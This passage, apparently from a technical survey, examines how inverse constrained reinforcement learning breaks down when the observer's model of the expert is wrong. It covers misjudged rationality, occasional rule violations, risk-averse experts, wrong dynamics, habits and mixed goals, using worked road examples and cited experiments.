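The definition also requires that the observer's model can produce every behaviour the expert might show. Constraint inference fails this condition whenever the assumed β is wrong. With the first road closed and a true β of 3, the driver splits her trips between the other two roads 95.3 to 4.7. An observer who assumes a β of 1 predicts a split of 73.1 to 26.9 if both of those roads are open, and no set of hard closures gives the true split.

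Even when inferring rewards, tolerance of a wrong β is a special case. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They also analyse wrong values of parameters such as the discount factor.

Under the MaxEnt model, an option's inferred reward depends on the logarithm of how often the expert chooses it, so a small difference in behaviour can change the inferred reward substantially. At $\beta = 1$, a road that appears on 1 trip in 10,000 has an inferred reward 4.6 units lower than a road that appears on 1 trip in 100, although their frequencies differ by less than 1 percentage point.

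Skalse and Abate proved their results for rewards. These results are most relevant to learned costs, since a penalty is part of a reward. They don't cover sets of hard constraints.

### One violation in a hundred trips

The rule that no demonstration may violate a constraint can make an observer discard overwhelming evidence. Suppose that $\beta = 1$, 99 trips take the second road, and one takes the first. That single trip forces the observer to reject a ban on the first road.

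One way to relax the rule is to assume that a small share $\rho$ of runs ignore the constraint:

$$P(\xi \mid C, \rho) = (1-\rho)\,P_C(\xi) + \rho\,P_0(\xi).$$

The runs that ignore the constraint follow the nominal distribution $P_0$. With $\rho = 0.02$, the probability of the second road is 0.721 under the ban and 0.245 without it, so each of the 99 trips on that road adds 1.081 nats. The probability of the first road falls from 0.665 to 0.0133 under the ban, so the one violation subtracts 3.9 nats. The total is about 103 nats in favour of the ban, which the hard model rules out.

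If the allowance is unnecessary, it worsens the fit only slightly. If all 100 trips took the second road, the hard model would gain 109.4 nats and the relaxed one 108.1. The relaxed model is also not very sensitive to the exact value of $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.02$, the ban would still fit better than no ban if 21 of the 100 trips used the first road and the rest used the second. At that point the observer should raise $\rho$ or ask whether the rule has exceptions.

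The formula gives the same answer whether the driver broke the rule or the GPS receiver recorded the wrong road, but the two cases need different corrections. GPS errors usually place a car on a nearby road, so a car recorded on a closed street beside an open one is weak evidence that the closed street is actually open. A deliberate violation may reveal an exception, such as an emergency, that a planner should know about.

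### Tests with violations and random movement

Liu and colleagues tested how four methods for learning constraint functions respond to expert violations. Their standard demonstrations exclude every expert run that breaks the true constraint. For this test, they made the expert take some random actions and included the resulting violations, so 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the trajectories contained at least one. A search for hard constraints would have rejected the true constraint in all three cases.

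The learned functions failed less abruptly, but agents trained with them broke the constraint more often and collected less reward as the share of violating demonstrations rose. Performance fell most with the binary classifier and the adversarial method. Anwar and colleagues' MaxEnt method was the most robust, though it also did much worse when 80 per cent of the demonstrations violated the constraint.

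A trained score can still identify a constraint when the expert sometimes violates it, because each update compares how often the expert and the current policy visit a state. If the expert enters a forbidden region on 5 per cent of steps and the policy does so on 60 per cent, the region's score still falls. But this doesn't explain why the MaxEnt method did better than the classifier, which makes a similar comparison. Violation rates stayed near zero in Hugessen and colleagues' later test with the same three proportions, so the effect may depend heavily on how researchers train the policies.

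Liu and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the robots' movements, at levels of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The methods were generally robust until the noise reached about 0.1. Moderate noise even lowered the violation rates of the MaxEnt method and the classifier, because both learned stricter constraints. Stricter constraints may make an agent safer, but the lower violation rates aren't evidence of more accurate inference, since forbidding half the map would also reduce violations.

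### Random outcomes and cautious experts

In *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Liu (2024) distinguish randomness in the environment from ignorance caused by limited data. They argue that human experts are often averse to risk, so an agent that considers only average costs can't reproduce their behaviour.

The method limits conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead of the average cost. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Suppose an icy road has a cost of 1 on 10 per cent of trips and no cost on the rest. The average cost is 0.1. The worst quarter of trips includes all the costly ones, so the CVaR at 0.25 is $0.10/0.25 = 0.4$. With a budget of 0.2, the icy road satisfies a limit on the average cost but violates a limit on the CVaR. An observer who wrongly assumed a limit on the average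 would need another explanation for why the expert avoids the road, such as a ban or a higher cost.

Xu and Liu deal with limited data by training a generative model to produce additional trajectories that resemble those of the expert and the current policy. On a small grid, the extra trajectories removed some false constraints from places that the expert's recorded trajectories hadn't visited. However, the generator's reward depends only on where a trajectory ends, so a generated path could cross a forbidden cell and still be treated as an expert trajectory.

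The method was tested on three grids where the environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. The table gives violation rates averaged over all three.

| Method | 1% random actions | 0.1% random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Liu | 19% | 18% |
| Classifier | 37% | 36% |
| Variational | 38% | 33% |
| Anwar and colleagues | 50% | 45% |
| Adversarial | 50% | 54% |

Xu and Liu's method is clearly better than the others here. But reducing the randomness tenfold barely changes its violation rate, so most of the remaining violations probably come from errors in the learned constraint or the policy. The method generally did best on five noisy robot tasks. It also earned the highest reward on a noisy motorway task, although the adversarial method had fewer violations there.

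Another test gave the agents the true constraint on a noisy Half-Cheetah. The agent with the CVaR limit usually broke the constraint less often than one with a limit on the average, though it was sometimes too cautious to earn much reward. This supports using CVaR to control a robot, but it doesn't show that CVaR helps an observer infer the constraint, because the agents already knew it. Xu and Liu also keep the likelihood for deterministic problems when they update the constraint, although their policy maximises causal entropy.

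An expert may be cautious about rewards as well as costs. Earlier, when the main road gave −2 and the mountain pass gave 0 or −4 with equal chance, the causal entropy model mistook a driver's caution for a closed pass. One common model of risk aversion values an uncertain reward at

$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\kappa R}\big],$$

where a higher $\kappa$ means more aversion to risk. With $\kappa = 1$, the pass is worth −3.3, and at $\beta = 1$ the driver takes it on 21 per cent of trips. Ten trips on the main road are then only 11 times more likely if the pass is closed than if it is open, compared with 1,024 times under the causal entropy model. The observer would have to estimate $\kappa$ as well as β, ideally from choices between roads that are known to be open.

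### When the observer has the wrong dynamics

An observer can also be wrong about the environment. In the first version of the mountain pass example, it snowed half the time and the driver took the pass on only 4.7 per cent of trips. An observer who thinks it snows on only 10 per cent of days expects her to take it on 73 per cent. Each trip on the main road then adds 1.31 nats of evidence for a closure, even though the observer's only error is about how often it snows.

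*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) shows that differences between the training environment and the one where an agent later operates can make inferred constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. Its method trains the agent against an opponent whose interference represents errors in the dynamics, then adjusts the constraint until the agent's behaviour matches the demonstrations. The method works with models of both noisy and exactly optimal experts. An agent trained this way should cope better with a slippery road, but the opponent can represent only the kinds of error its designer allows.

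In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues study reward learning with causal entropy when the expert and the learner face different dynamics. They prove a tight upper bound on the learner's loss in performance, based on the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of transition probabilities. In the snow example, the probabilities of snow and of a clear pass each differ by 0.4, so the sum is 0.8. The bound applies to the learner's reward, so it doesn't limit how many false constraints an observer would infer.

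Zhang and colleagues directly analyse how changes in the learned dynamics model affect the inferred constraint when the observer knows the constraint's form and has to find only its parameters. Under certain regularity conditions, a small change in the model's weights causes at most a roughly proportional change in the recovered parameters, though the factor of proportionality depends on the problem and can be large. The result applies only close to a given solution, so it doesn't cover an error as large as the one about the snow.

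### Habits and different goals

The likelihood treats every trip as a new decision, but people often repeat what they did last time. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads on her first trip, then reconsiders with a probability of 10 per cent before each later trip and otherwise takes the same road. An observer records 50 trips, all on the second road. At $\beta = 1$, the usual formula gives 55 nats of evidence that the first road is closed. A model that includes the habit gives 3.6 nats, because most trips repeat an earlier choice. For the same reason, one trip each by 50 people is much better evidence than 50 trips by one person.

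Misjudging a traveller's goals can cause similar errors. A sightseer who values the view from the 4 km road at 5 units would take that road on 94 per cent of trips, even when all three roads are open. An observer who assumes she wants only a short trip would wrongly infer that both shorter roads are closed.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, model a group of experts who share hard constraints but want different things. Each expert belongs to one of $K$ types. A type makes up a share $q_k$ of the group and has its own reward weights $w_k$, so a trajectory that obeys the constraints has the probability

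$$P(\xi \mid C) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, \frac{e^{w_k^\top f(\xi)}}{Z(C, w_k)}.$$

The observer doesn't know which type produced each trajectory, so the method first estimates the probability that it came from each type, then uses these probabilities to update the types' shares and reward weights. Next it adds constraints by greedy search, scoring each unvisited state by how much banning it would raise the likelihood of all the trajectories together. It repeats this cycle several times. Because the method also learns the scale of the weights, it in effect estimates a separate β for each type.

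Shah and colleagues tested this on a small grid with forbidden water tiles. Ten demonstrations came from an expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. The method classified the water tiles as forbidden, but it did the same to several ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited.

On a five-by-five grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' search and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' network. The first two methods give yes-or-no answers, so their errors correspond to an average of less than one wrong cell and about six wrong cells, respectively.

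Separating the two types of expert can't account for most of this improvement. Over 50 repetitions, the version with two types had an error of 0.0233 and found 95.5 per cent of the forbidden states, compared with 0.0267 and 93.5 per cent for a version with only one type. The false positive rates were almost equal. Learning the reward weights from the demonstrations probably matters more, since the earlier methods take the reward as given. Two goals on a small grid are an easy case, and separating types could help more when the experts' goals are more varied.

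Rewards and constraints are again hard to tell apart when they are learned together. In this experiment water is also a feature in the reward, and the method gave it a negative weight for both experts. The more strongly the learned reward discourages water, the less banning it increases the likelihood. Whether the observer classes water as forbidden or merely discouraged then depends on the stopping threshold, and Shah and colleagues call setting this threshold "arguably the most critical step". They got the fewest false positives with a threshold of 2 nats per trajectory, which requires a ban to eliminate 86 per cent of the remaining probability. A threshold this strict could also miss many real constraints. The observer must also choose the number of types in advance.

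### Methods that assume a nearly perfect expert

Some methods avoid choosing β by assuming that the expert makes almost no mistakes. As β grows in the three-road example, the evidence that the unused shorter road is closed increases without bound, and the evidence that the longer one is closed falls to zero. Chou and colleagues' original method and Zhang and colleagues' method of October 2026 both work at this limit. Zhang and colleagues' method marks variations on the expert's behaviour as forbidden if they would earn more reward.

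These methods never infer a constraint against an option just because it is unattractive and unused. But any small mistake by the expert can produce a false constraint, because the basic rule does not account for how much reward the expert gave up.

Zhang and colleagues tested their rule by comparing the variations it selected with the true constraints. On three of five robot tasks, every selected variation broke the constraint at some point. On the other two, 92 and 95 per cent did. These are good results for experts that weren't perfectly optimal, though violations were already common on these tasks. In the benchmark's suboptimal data for Walker, for example, about 74 per cent of steps broke the constraint.

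The method is more sensitive to errors in the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the exact reward with one learned by a neural network, violations rose on all five tasks, by factors of about two to six. On the blocked Ant task they rose from 15 to 89 steps per run. The method depends on how the reward changes with small changes in behaviour, and a network can predict rewards accurately while getting these slopes wrong. When the network was also trained to match the slopes, violations returned to about their original level on two tasks, but on the blocked Ant task they fell only to 67. Someone who knows a person's goal only roughly would have the same problem and would not have the exact slopes to train on.

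### How little comes from people

Almost all of this evidence comes from artificial experts. Xu and Liu describe their motorway task as learning from human drivers, but they built it on Liu and colleagues' benchmark, where trained agents supply the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues sampled their experts from the MaxEnt model itself, and Zhang and colleagues also used simulated experts.

This field's few tests on people are small, such as Scobee and Sastry's experiment with 16 volunteers and Stocking and colleagues' seven drives of a scale car. The errors in both probably came from consistent habits, such as passing on the left or turning early. A lower β can't represent these habits, because it only spreads choices more evenly.

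Neither experiment measured how well an exponential rule predicts the detours people take. To test this, researchers could ask the same people to walk or drive around known obstacles that add detours of different lengths, estimate β from some of the layouts, and predict the routes in the others. If the predictions failed mainly on short detours, the observer would know to distrust an inferred constraint when breaking it would save the expert only a few metres.
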